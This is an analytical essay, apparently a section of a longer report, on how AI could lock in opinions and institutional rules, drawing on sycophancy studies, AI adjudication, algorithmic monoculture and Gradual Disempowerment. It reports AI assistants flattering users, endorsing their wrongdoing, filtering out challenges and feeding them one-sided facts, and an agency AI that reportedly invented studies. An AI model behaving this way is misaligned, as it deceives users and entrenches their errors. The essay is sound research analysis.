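A society's opinions can stop changing while its members still disagree. If each person's views harden, the public stays about as divided as it was when the hardening began. This happens in a variant of the Pólya urn model in which each of 1,000 people has a private urn, so that only their own earlier opinions influence them. After enough draws, the share of red balls in each urn barely changes, but the shares differ from person to person, spread evenly from almost all red to almost all blue.

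An AI assistant that reflects each user's views back to them could gradually entrench those views, even if AI also made people's wording more alike.

### How an assistant could harden a view

To keep users in the views they already hold, an assistant would first have to learn those views. People reveal a good deal about themselves in ordinary requests, and some assistants keep notes on past conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) studied people who used a chatbot for everyday tasks and then rated how closely answers on political topics matched their views. A record of earlier conversations often made models more agreeable, but their political answers moved towards the user's views only if the models could infer those views from the record.

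When a user states a view and the assistant agrees, the user may be encouraged to put forward a bolder version, which the assistant also agrees with. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes this cycle in its account of a formal model of delusional spiraling.

The assistant could also shield its user's views from challenge. If it summarises the news or chooses search results, it can leave out what the user would dislike. When a challenge still reaches the user, for example from a colleague, the assistant can supply a rebuttal.

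The table shows the chance that a woman keeps an opinion without a break if she faces ten serious challenges to it every year, each with a 5 per cent chance of changing her mind.

| What her assistant does | Ten years | A century |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6% | almost zero |
| Filters out half of the challenges | 8% | almost zero |
| Supplies rebuttals that cut each challenge's chance to 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
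| Both | 78% | 8% |

In this example, rebuttals protect her opinion much better than filtering does. But even with both, the opinion would probably not survive a century, so entrenchment this strong could last through several elections without coming close to lock-in. Researchers have mostly studied how assistants agree with people, and they know much less about the effect of years of filtering and rebuttals.

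### How often models side with their users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared the answers of 11 models with those of people. Among answers that took a side, they measured the share that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On requests for everyday advice, people endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was "48% higher" on average, which must mean percentage points, because a chart that The Decoder reproduces puts the models between 38 and 55 percentage points above people. The average model therefore endorsed the action about 87 per cent of the time.

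That figure leaves out answers that took no side. The median model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests. However, the same team points out in a preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) that an assistant may also seem to approve of a plan simply by helping someone carry it out.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected only posts where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of these posts. The human rate was zero only because the posts were selected this way, and individual readers must sometimes have disagreed with the vote. Even so, posters who wanted to know how their behaviour looked to others would have learned little from these models.

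Developers also measure sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them. OpenAI designed that test, but the result suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy a good deal. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and other models of about that age, so the rates they found may not hold for the models people use in late 2026.

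### Effects on certainty and extremity

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI system over eight turns. Participants who received sycophantic replies rated themselves more in the right than those whose AI did not take their side, by 1.0 points on a seven-point scale in the live chat and by up to 2.1 points in the imagined quarrels. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Whether people were told that a reply came from a human or an AI made no significant difference. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the effect arose partly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often.

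None of these experiments included a group that received no reply, so part of the gap may have come from critical replies making people less sure of themselves rather than from flattery making them surer.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in politics, in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Participants first stated how far they supported gun control, for instance, and how certain they were (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot because it validated them, but it hardened their views mainly by giving them one-sided facts. An assistant that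 stopped flattering people but still selected facts to suit them might therefore entrench their views nearly as much. The work was still a preprint without peer review when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how selected evidence can make people certain even when every item is true. Its 557 participants worked with AI agents on a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In the original, players learn that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and try to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12, which fits. The real rule is any three ascending numbers, so testing only triples that match the guess never exposes the mistake.

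A player might give her narrow guess a 10 per cent chance and the broad rule 90 per cent. If one in ten of the triples that fit the broad rule also fits the narrow one, and she believes the AI is showing her random examples of the true rule, each example that fits her guess should multiply the odds of her guess being right by ten. Three examples would raise her confidence in it from 10 per cent to over 99 per cent. But an AI that picks examples to fit her guess would have shown her the same three whichever rule was true, so they give her no evidence about which rule is true.

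In the experiment, ordinary language models suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as models instructed to be sycophantic. People who saw an unbiased sample of examples discovered the rule five times as often.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a chatbot similar to ChatGPT was sycophantic on average across 30 tasks but made people's choices less polarised. Participants also used a more sycophantic version, and the order in which they used the two made no difference, which suggests that the first chatbot didn't just seem critical by comparison.

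These results are compatible if a sycophantic answer can still be less one-sided than the person who asked for it. Someone who can think of nine reasons for her plan and one against may get an answer with six reasons for and four against. The answer still favors her plan, but it gives her more reasons against it than she had thought of. An assistant would then harden views only if it were more one-sided than what its users would otherwise have thought or read.

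### The comparison with recommender systems

People had similar worries about recommender systems, which might fill a person's social media feed with views they already hold. Experiments have given conflicting results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources in some users' feeds by about a third for three months around the 2020 US election. They found no measurable effect on polarisation or on how extreme people's views were. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed X users' feeds for ten days. Showing people fewer posts hostile to political opponents made their feelings towards the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and showing them more made those feelings colder.

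One team reduced agreement, while the other changed hostility. But the Facebook result is a reason not to assume that hearing more agreement necessarily makes people more extreme. An assistant might still have a larger effect than a feed, because it replies to the user's own argument and no stranger can interrupt the conversation.

### Loosening firm beliefs

AI can also weaken firmly held beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to argue against the theory and could answer each person's evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still that much lower two months later. Most conspiracy believers rarely meet anyone who knows their evidence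 well enough to answer it, so an AI that can do so removes one of the belief's protections.

However, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* found that language models can also increase belief in conspiracy theories, so the model's instructions matter a great deal.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with one of three chatbots. Among those whose chatbot always disagreed, 59 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 33 per cent of those whose chatbot always agreed and 31 per cent of those whose chatbot was balanced. The difference between the disagreeing and agreeing chatbots was not statistically significant. People were about as likely to change their minds with the agreeing chatbot as with the balanced one.

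The political side a chatbot appears to be on may also matter. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) compared agreeing and disagreeing chatbots from the participant's own political side and from the other side. It found that polarisation fell when chatbots defied participants' expectations. An agreeable chatbot might therefore reduce its user's hostility towards political opponents if it seemed to speak for those opponents.

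### Whether users would choose to be challenged

The researchers wrote the instructions for the chatbot in Costello's experiments, but a believer at home could choose a different chatbot. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants preferred chatbots that validated them to ones that challenged them. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to return to it. Developers who train on users' ratings, or who want users to come back, therefore have a reason to give users the validation they like.

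Users may also not recognise sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues write of people's "blindness" to sycophantic AI, because participants saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) seems to contradict this. People gave highly sycophantic chatbots much higher sycophancy ratings than less sycophantic ones, and a random rating from the first group would exceed one from the second about 95 per cent of the time. But those people were answering questions about sycophancy, and the conversations were about personal and moral matters. Someone whose chatbot agrees with her about gun control may simply think that it is right.

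People have a reason to want an assistant that challenges them when their mistakes would harm them. A programmer whose assistant praises broken code will soon find out, and may switch to another. A voter who is wrong about immigration suffers almost no personal consequences, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. A company might therefore sell an assistant that criticizes users' code but indulges their political views, even if nobody planned it that way.

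Companies may lose fewer users than expected when their chatbots disagree with people, though. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, participants were less likely to recognise a chatbot's stance when it disagreed with them, possibly because it did so respectfully. The reduction in polarisation doesn't seem to depend on this confusion, since the results also held among participants who clearly recognised the chatbot's stance.

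### Choosing never to change one's mind

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher now at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, described a more extreme possibility in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had suggested that many of the routes to value lock-in involve a seizure of power, by people or by AI. Cotra replied that something like "social media++" could also cause lock-in. AI systems might become far better at building an information bubble for each person, who could keep their original beliefs "with superintelligent help preventing them from changing their mind". Large parts of society could become impervious to persuasion even if power stayed widely distributed.

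Cotra described this scenario as imaginable but did not say how likely it was. It requires assistants to be better at protecting their users' views than other people's AI systems are at changing them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could out-persuade elite debaters, so those other systems would be strong persuaders. But the assistant would have the advantage of controlling which arguments reach its user, and it could always reply last.

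In the same interview, Cotra hoped that AI could help people find the truth together and agree on compromises. She worried that AI might not be very good at this when it was most needed, because developers find it easier to train skills that they can check quickly. It is much easier to train an AI to write a plausible white paper, which a reader can approve with one click, than to carry out a year-long plan. Training an AI to help someone think well for decades is hard for the same reason, whereas an assistant that pleases its user gets a good rating the same day.

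Everyone in Cotra's scenario could still stop using their assistant. MacAskill's essay for Forethought considers people who give up the ability to change course. He expects that people will probably one day be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. This would be easiest for digital people, whose minds would be editable code, but advances in neuroscience might eventually allow it for biological people too. A religious zealot might make himself permanently certain of his faith, so that no evidence could change his mind. A party loyalist might adopt an irrevocable preference for her party to prove her devotion. Some preferences would also be self-preserving, such as wanting to obey a certain teacher and wanting to keep that desire.

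MacAskill adds that extremists may not be the only ones to do this, because a community might press its members to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views it condemns. In Tocqueville's account, silent dissenters are a safeguard because their doubts can eventually bring an opinion down. But if a community could check that its members had really changed their minds, lip service would no longer be enough and the silent dissenters would disappear. Each member would have made a deliberate and drastic choice about herself, without anyone necessarily choosing the result for society.

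The technology for this does not exist, and many people would presumably refuse to use it. MacAskill worries most about cases in which people who modify themselves will also hold power for an extremely long time.

### Whether fixed disagreement is value lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of global value lock-in requires the range of values among powerful actors to narrow permanently. Those actors don't have to agree, so three permanently opposed camps could meet the definition, as could a single camp.

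It is less obvious that uncertainty would fall. Anyone could have predicted at the start that the average long-run red share across the 1,000 private urns would almost certainly be within three percentage points of a half. Uncertainty about the public's average could therefore hardly fall, even though each person's views became fixed. Real societies are different because opinion can shift as a whole, as it did on votes for women. Before people's views hardened, nobody could be sure which of these shifts would happen. Afterwards, most of them would be very unlikely, and this fall in uncertainty could make fixed disagreement a form of lock-in.

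Most of the views that such a society lost would be ones few people held yet. If European opinion had stopped changing in 1700, Catholics and Protestants would have kept disagreeing about a great deal, and the range of opinion might have seemed wide to them. But hardly anyone in Europe thought then that slavery should end everywhere, and that view would have stayed rare.

Hardened opinions could still leave much undecided. If two fixed camps each had about half of the voters, small changes in turnout could keep shifting power between them indefinitely. Nobody could predict who would govern in a given year, although the range of policies would stay much the same. Children also form their own views and may disagree with parents whose opinions have hardened. For entrenchment to outlast one generation, parents would have to pass on their views, perhaps by choosing their children's assistants,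 or the same people would have to stay alive and in power. Otherwise, entrenchment would delay changes of opinion by a few decades, until the people who held the old views had died.

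## How AI could fix the rules of institutions

Institutions could carry lock-in past a single generation more easily than hardened opinions could, because a court or a benefits office can apply the same rule long after everyone who wrote it is dead. Institutions already resist change without AI, but they change more than their written rules suggest, because the people who apply the rules keep finding slightly new ways to read them. AI could strengthen that resistance and remove much of this reinterpretation.

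### Why institutions resist change, and how they change anyway

The political scientist Paul Pierson extended Arthur's economics to politics in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). An institution is expensive to set up, people learn to work within it, and they make plans that depend on everyone else using it too. All of this increases the benefit of keeping the institution. In many countries, for example, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If such a country switched to having workers save for their own old age, one generation would have to pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. The longer the scheme runs, the more people depend on it and the harder the switch becomes.

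Pierson also argued that politics lacks some of the forces that correct mistakes in markets. Citizens can't switch to a competing ministry the way customers can leave a firm that sells a bad product. It is often hard to tell whether a policy has failed. Politicians who face an election in two years gain little from a reform that takes twenty years to show benefits, and people in power can write rules that protect their decisions from their successors.

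In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen set out to explain why institutions change. Lawmakers can replace a rule or add a new one beside it. A rule's effect can also change while its text stays the same, because the world around it changes. Inflation, for example, erodes a minimum wage that nobody raises. Or the people who apply the rule may use it in a new way. The US Constitution has promised everyone "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. In 1896 the Supreme Court held that those words allowed states to segregate railway carriages, and in 1954 it held that segregated schools violated them.

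In Mahoney and Thelen's account, the kind of institutional change depends on how easily opponents can block a formal change and how much discretion people have in applying the existing rule. If they have little discretion, reformers have to add or replace rules openly, where opponents can notice the attempt. An agency can reduce its officials' discretion just by buying an AI system that makes their decisions for them. Because this leaves the rule itself unchanged, a legislature may have nothing to vote on.

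### Learning from past decisions

An AI system trained on past decisions can eliminate a minority interpretation of a rule. Suppose claimants sometimes miss a deadline because they were in hospital, and 70 per cent of officials refuse these late claims while the rest accept them. If a developer trains a system to predict the usual decision as accurately as possible, it will refuse all of these claims, because refusal is always the more likely decision. If the developer later retrains the system on recent decisions, those will contain no examples of the more generous interpretation.

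The system could instead accept 30 per cent of late claims at random. No agency would want to defend that in court, although chance already affects claimants when the outcome depends on which official opens the file.

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, describe a wider shift towards "codified justice", which favours standard rules over discretion. They contrast it with "equitable justice", in which judges use moral judgement to fit each decision to the case. Codified justice is older than AI, and a Jotwell review of the article notes that they trace it to the US federal sentencing guidelines and the tables that officials use to award disability benefits.

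One argument is that AI could change what people value through a feedback loop. AI offers cheap, consistent decisions that look impartial. As people get used to these, they may come to see consistency as the main point of justice and human discretion as a source of error, which makes them want more AI. The law might then change to suit AI. In some American states a killing can count as murder if the killer acted with a "malignant heart", a moral judgement that no dataset records directly. Legislators could replace that standard with something an AI system can measure. Anyone who later wanted human judges back would have to change the law as well as the software.

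Re and Solow-Niederman also point out that a human judiciary updates itself without anyone planning it. Judges grow older, live through new events and retire. If 5 per cent of judges leave each year, 40 per cent of the bench will be new after ten years, and the newcomers will have grown up in a somewhat different society. An AI adjudicator has no turnover, so people have to decide that its values are out of date and agree on replacements.

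The article predates modern chatbots, and this part of it applies less well to them. A large language model can read about last week's events, and it will write a respectable argument for a reading of a rule that no court has ever adopted, but only if someone asks for one. A benefits office that asks its model how to decide a claim "in line with existing practice" will get an answer that follows existing practice.

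Some changes in the law also begin when a judge notices something that earlier judges had missed. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch to argue that AI adjudication interferes with the law's ability to help people notice such things. If she is right, keeping a model's training data up to date wouldn't solve the problem, because the data would record only what people had already noticed.

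### When many offices use one model

Officials in different places often read the same rule differently. This is unfair to claimants, but it is also how institutions try out new readings. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many separate decision-makers rely on the same model or closely similar ones, could remove this variation even if the model's decisions were good.

Suppose each of 100 officials independently has a 2 per cent chance each year of trying a new reading of a rule. The chance that at least one of them tries it in a given year is 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If all 100 follow one model with the same 2 per cent chance, that figure falls to 2 per cent. The table adds two cases in which the officials are split among several independent models.

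| Who decides | Chance that someone tries the new reading within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 officials | 87% | almost certain |
| 20 models | 33% | 98% |
| 5 models | 10% | 64% |
| 1 model | 2% | 18% |

In every row, two offices in a hundred try the new reading each year on average. With separate officials, two offices might try it while the other 98 carry on as before, so a court or a minister can compare the results. If all the offices use one model, they switch together or not at all, so a switch leaves no office for comparison and a mistake affects every claimant in the country.

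The example assumes that the model gives every office the same answer. Language models vary their answers somewhat, which could preserve a little experimentation by accident, but an agency that wants consistency will try to suppress the variation. Buying from several companies may help less than the table suggests, because Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often gave very similar answers to open-ended requests.

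Offices might adopt the same AI model even if they would all be better off with different ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They modelled two firms that each choose between their own judgement and a more accurate shared algorithm. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But together they may hire worse people than if both had relied on their own judgement, because firms that judge independently don't make the same mistakes.

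Sharing only part of a system can have some of the same effect. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues found that when decision-makers shared training data, they were reliably more likely to reject the same individuals. The results for sharing a large general model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it to each task. A government could therefore probably keep some variety by having offices adapt a common model separately, though claimants would then ask why the office in the next town had decided differently.

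Variation in how a rule is read hurts some present claimants. Most new readings are probably no better than the old one, and each has to be tested on somebody's case. The people who benefit from a good new reading mostly come later, which is one reason an agency under pressure to be fair today may give up variation without seeing it as a loss.

### Officials who refuse or bend a rule

Some officials know what a rule requires and don't apply it. In eighteenth-century England, a thief who took goods worth 40 shillings from a house could hang. Juries who thought this too harsh often valued the goods at 39 shillings, whatever they were worth. Their verdicts saved individual thieves and showed Parliament that the public would not enforce the law as written. Parliament abolished the death penalty for most such crimes in the 1820s and 1830s. If an AI system had valued the goods accurately, more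 thieves would have been hanged and Parliament would have had less reason to reconsider the law.

Hartzog and Silbey (2026), law professors at Boston University, make the loss of such people central to *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue that AI damages institutions by undermining human expertise, cutting short the reflection and conflict that go into decisions, and isolating people from each other. They think an institution becomes more "ossified" the more it uses AI. One of their examples is an AI filter that decides which medical bills an insurer will pay. The patient learns that her costs have gone up but not which rule raised them, so she can't easily argue that the rule is wrong. The staff who might once have noticed a bad rule no longer apply it themselves.

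They also argue that an AI system can't challenge its superiors as a person can, because it has nothing to lose and its objection carries no weight. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders in 1983 when a warning system reported an American missile launch. He correctly judged it a false alarm. Whistleblowers similarly risk their jobs, which is partly why people take them seriously.

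AI models refuse some instructions because developers train them to. But if every office uses the same model, they will all get the same refusals. A government with 10,000 human officials has to expect that some will refuse a bad order on grounds of conscience, and it cannot know which ones. With a single model, it can test the order in advance and, if the model refuses, reword the order or replace the model.

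Official discretion has also often protected existing arrangements. Registrars in the American South used their discretion over literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and it took federal law to stop them. A machine that applied the written rule consistently would have been an improvement, at least if the rule had been fair. So when officials lose discretion, institutions lose one way of resisting reform as well as one way of changing.

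A little human independence may be enough for new readings to keep appearing. Suppose the 100 officials all consult a model that never tries the new reading, but each has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of overriding it in favour of that reading, a tenth of their earlier willingness to experiment. The chance that at least one of them does so is still 18 per cent in a given year and 86 per cent within ten years. Keeping an official who can overrule the system is much better than having none, provided that she reads the files and her superiors don't punish her for disagreeing.

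In football, according to a review in Jotwell, video technology generally settles whether a goal has been scored, but only advises the referee on penalties and sendings-off. The reviewer worries that even advice may push referees to apply the letter of the rule, when they used to ask what was fair.

Hartzog and Silbey call AI "a death sentence for civic institutions", which goes further than the evidence on discretion. In their view, institutions that can't adapt and have lost public trust will not survive. If so, AI would make institutions rigid for a while and then destroy them, and what came next might be very uncertain. For their rules to become locked in, institutions would have to be both rigid and durable, and to last they would have to keep working well enough that people put up with them.

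Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* includes the abstract of Andrew Perlman's reply to Hartzog and Silbey. He thinks they compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, with open deliberation and free inquiry, when real courts and universities often fall well short of this. His criticism is fair. Staff in a backlogged benefits office who have eight minutes per file do not spend that time reflecting on the purpose of the rule. An AI system that cleared the routine files might even give them time for the unusual ones, where a new interpretation of the rule is most likely to start.

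### Institutions that need people less

An institution might also stop responding to people because it no longer needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* builds its argument on this possibility. It claims that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, buying and protesting. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human work and thought.

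People are both the main workers and the main customers in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. A woman can buy coffee because thousands of strangers are paid to grow, ship and brew it, and because other people will pay for her work. If AI did most of the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. This could happen without any company wanting it. Each company hands over more decisions to AI because its competitors do, and those that insist on close human oversight fall behind. Students who expect AI to take over a profession also have little reason to train for it, which speeds up the process.

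The paper treats culture as a competition among ideas and practices that spread from person to person. The harm an ideology did has always limited its spread, because an ideology that ruined its believers lost the people who spread it. If AI systems produced and passed on much of the culture, an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed people. Societies would also have less time to learn how to resist it.

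States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. The paper compares an AI-powered state to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources, so their governments depend less on their citizens. Even a dictatorship can't treat its security forces, or the population it recruits them from, too badly, because soldiers may refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt, a check that automated forces would weaken.

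The paper argues that relying on a healthy state to correct a failing economy may only move the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy what they needed, but they would depend on the government while it depended less on them. Likewise, a government that protected its citizens from manipulative AI content would gain considerable power over what they could read.

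The strongest evidence for this argument is historical, and it is mixed. Oil income seems to make governments less accountable in many countries, but Norway has had a lot of it since the 1970s and is still a democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that established institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them. Path dependence could protect people's influence for a long time, just as it protects bad rules.

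The claim that institutions now serve people fairly well is also doubtful. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared public opinion with US policy on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for what wealthy people and organised groups wanted, it found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Even when large majorities wanted a change, they usually didn't get it. Other political scientists have objected that average and wealthy Americans agree on most issues, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary people have less influence to lose to AI than *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes, but they are also in a weaker position to stop the process.

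Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the paper for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks it treats technology as the cause of change and people as passive. The feedback loops it describes all make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a trend. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also stresses that people act on their expectations. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise long before it does. He calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity".

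This criticism is partly unfair. *Gradual Disempowerment* does ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and it devotes a section to checks and balances. It argues that the same incentives affect every part of society at once, so companies that profit from AI will use their money to influence politics and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that it says little about conflict, and the timing of conflict matters a lot. A strike works only while an employer needs workers. If fear makes people act early, they will still have most of their leverage, but they may not if they wait until the harm is obvious. The paper's mechanism looks much more dangerous if they wait, and the paper gives no way to predict whether they will.

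Even if the argument succeeds, it describes an unusual kind of lock-in. The rules of an economy run by and for AI systems might change constantly, and culture would change faster, according to the paper. But ordinary people would permanently have little say in those changes. This meets the definition of lock-in for one very important feature of society, while many others would remain open to change.

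### What courts and agencies already do

Chinese courts have gone furthest towards making judges' decisions consistent. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Regulate AI* (2023) describes systems that show judges similar past cases before they decide, and issue an "abnormal judgment warning" if a proposed outcome departs significantly from past data. Previously, judges' superiors reviewed decisions, but this proved impractical and undermined the authority of the judge who had heard the case. One district of Suzhou has also tried a "one-click" process that drafts a sentence and the grounds for the decision.

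A warning leaves the judge free to decide as she thinks right, but a formal notice that a new reading departs from established practice could discourage cautious judges from trying one. The warnings might also help reformers, because a court could use them to find cases where judges had begun to disagree with established practice, and then consider whether those judges had good reasons.

In the United States, the use of AI has been less orderly. In October 2025 two federal judges acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to help draft rulings that the judges later had to withdraw because of errors. Hartzog and Silbey report that the Department of Government Efficiency, set up under President Trump in 2025, used AI to monitor federal employees and to combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. They say it also automated roles whose holders could have resisted questionable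 decisions. The Food and Drug Administration moved parts of its approval process to an AI system called Elsa, which, according to employees, invented studies.

These cases show that agencies will adopt AI before it is reliable, but they don't show that AI has made decisions more alike or that people appeal less often. There are better measurements of older attempts to standardise decisions. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) estimated that the expected gap between the average sentences of two typical federal judges was 17 per cent before the sentencing guidelines and 11 per cent in the years after. Binding rules therefore reduced the variation, though most of it remained. In 2005, after the guidelines had been in force for less than twenty years, the Supreme Court made them advisory, and judges regained much of their freedom.

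In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a defendant's risk score when deciding on pretrial release. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed their decisions at first, then gradually returned towards their old habits. Human discretion was harder to remove than the law's supporters had expected. This is reassuring about tools that only advise, but it is little evidence about systems that decide a claim before any official sees it.

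Appeals are the usual way to reopen such decisions, and they work only if someone at the next stage is willing to disagree. Hartzog and Silbey cite a Dutch case in which an automated system falsely accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud and left them without recourse. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but by then many families had spent years in debt. An appeal body that used the same model as the original office would be less likely to reach a different answer. But claimants can now use a chatbot to write an appeal in minutes. If many more do so, agencies could face more challenges to their rules, and judges could have more chances to reconsider those rules.

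### Whether software makes institutions easier to reform

The most natural objection is that software is easier to change than people. A minister who wants 10,000 officials to apply a rule more generously has to write guidance and retrain staff, which takes time, and some of them will ignore her. If they all use one AI system, she can change its instructions overnight. She can also test the new version on last year's cases first to see who would gain or lose. Re and Solow-Niederman accept that AI could make bias more visible and easier to correct. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to help draft new laws and to review and amend existing ones.

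Government software has not always been so easy to change. In April 2020, as millions of Americans lost their jobs, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that the state's benefits system still ran on. But AI that writes and tests code should make such problems less common, so the objection will probably get stronger.

The objection is about how easily an institution can change once somebody tries to change it. It doesn't address whether anyone with the power to do so will try. The chance of reform in any year is roughly the chance of a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. The figures in the table are invented.

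| | Chance of a serious attempt each year | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of reform each year | Time until reform is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human offices | 20% | 10% | 2% | 34 years |
| AI system, same demand for reform | 20% | 90% | 18% | under 4 years |
| AI system, far less demand | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 77 years |

With these numbers, AI would make reform less likely overall only if attempts at reform became more than nine times rarer. Anyone who thinks AI will fix the rules of institutions in place should explain what would cause such a large drop.

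Rules could become fixed partly because institutions lose the people who notice problems. Much of the pressure for reform starts with officials tired of applying a bad rule, judges who criticise a law as they enforce it, and juries like the ones who undervalued stolen goods. If an AI system applies the rule smoothly, nobody inside the institution suffers from it, and people outside might not know it exists. Re and Solow-Niederman add that critics would need technical skills to challenge a data-based decision. They also argue that developers who promise improvements to win early customers have less reason to deliver them once those customers depend on the product.

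The rest of the explanation would have to come from the mechanism that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. A government that needed its citizens' taxes and labour less would have less reason to look for rules that served them badly, even if those rules were easy to correct. Such rules could also persist under Tocqueville's tutelary power, because citizens who had lost the habit of running their own affairs might not ask for anything different.

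Demand for reform could also rise. If people know that a change takes almost no time or effort, "it would take years" is no longer an excuse, and a politician can promise to fix a rule within a week of taking office. Farrell and colleagues point out that societies have brought powerful social technologies under control before, with libel laws and editors for print, and with deposit insurance and regulators for markets. But people inside and outside those industries had to work for these arrangements over a long period and then keep revising them.

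Who controls the software matters as much as how often anyone wants to change it. Slow bureaucracies that resist change have frustrated many reformers, but also governments that wanted to abolish a right or punish an opponent. If one AI system did the bureaucracy's work, each new government could reverse its predecessor's decisions nationwide in a day. As long as elections kept changing who was in charge, governments might reverse rules more often than they do now, which is the opposite of lock-in. But a group that stayed in power could undo any reform it disliked just as quickly, and could go further by having AI enforce its constitution.

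## What has ended long periods of stability, and whether AI would weaken it

Societies have kept the same institutions and customs for centuries without AI, and then lost them, sometimes within a few years. Gradual lock-in would require something to stop the forces that ended those periods of stability.

### China's examination system

Mill's example of a society that had stood still was China, whose examination system is probably the strongest case of long stability. Emperors began selecting officials by written examination in 587, and this system, called keju, lasted with some interruptions until 1905. The economist Yasheng Huang, in *The Rise and Fall of the East* (2023), sees it as a tool for making ideas and norms uniform. He compared it to a massive standardised test on a single subject, the Confucian classics, in an interview with China Leadership Monitor (2023). It gave the state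 a large class of officials who thought alike. According to The Christian Science Monitor's summary of his argument, the system also took the most talented men and so left society without an independent intelligentsia.

China's examination system depended a good deal on rulers' choices. Rulers founded it, decided which commentaries on the classics candidates had to follow, and could suspend it. The Mongols held no regular examinations for decades after conquering China, then revived them in 1315.

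But the examinations also created their own support. Huang writes, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2022), that they absorbed the time, effort and "cognitive investments" of much of the population. A family that had paid for a son's years of study wanted the examinations to continue. Men who had passed them set the next papers. Any new dynasty needed people to run the country, and the people who knew how had trained for the examinations. The Manchus had their own language and customs, but they kept the system after conquering China in the seventeenth century.

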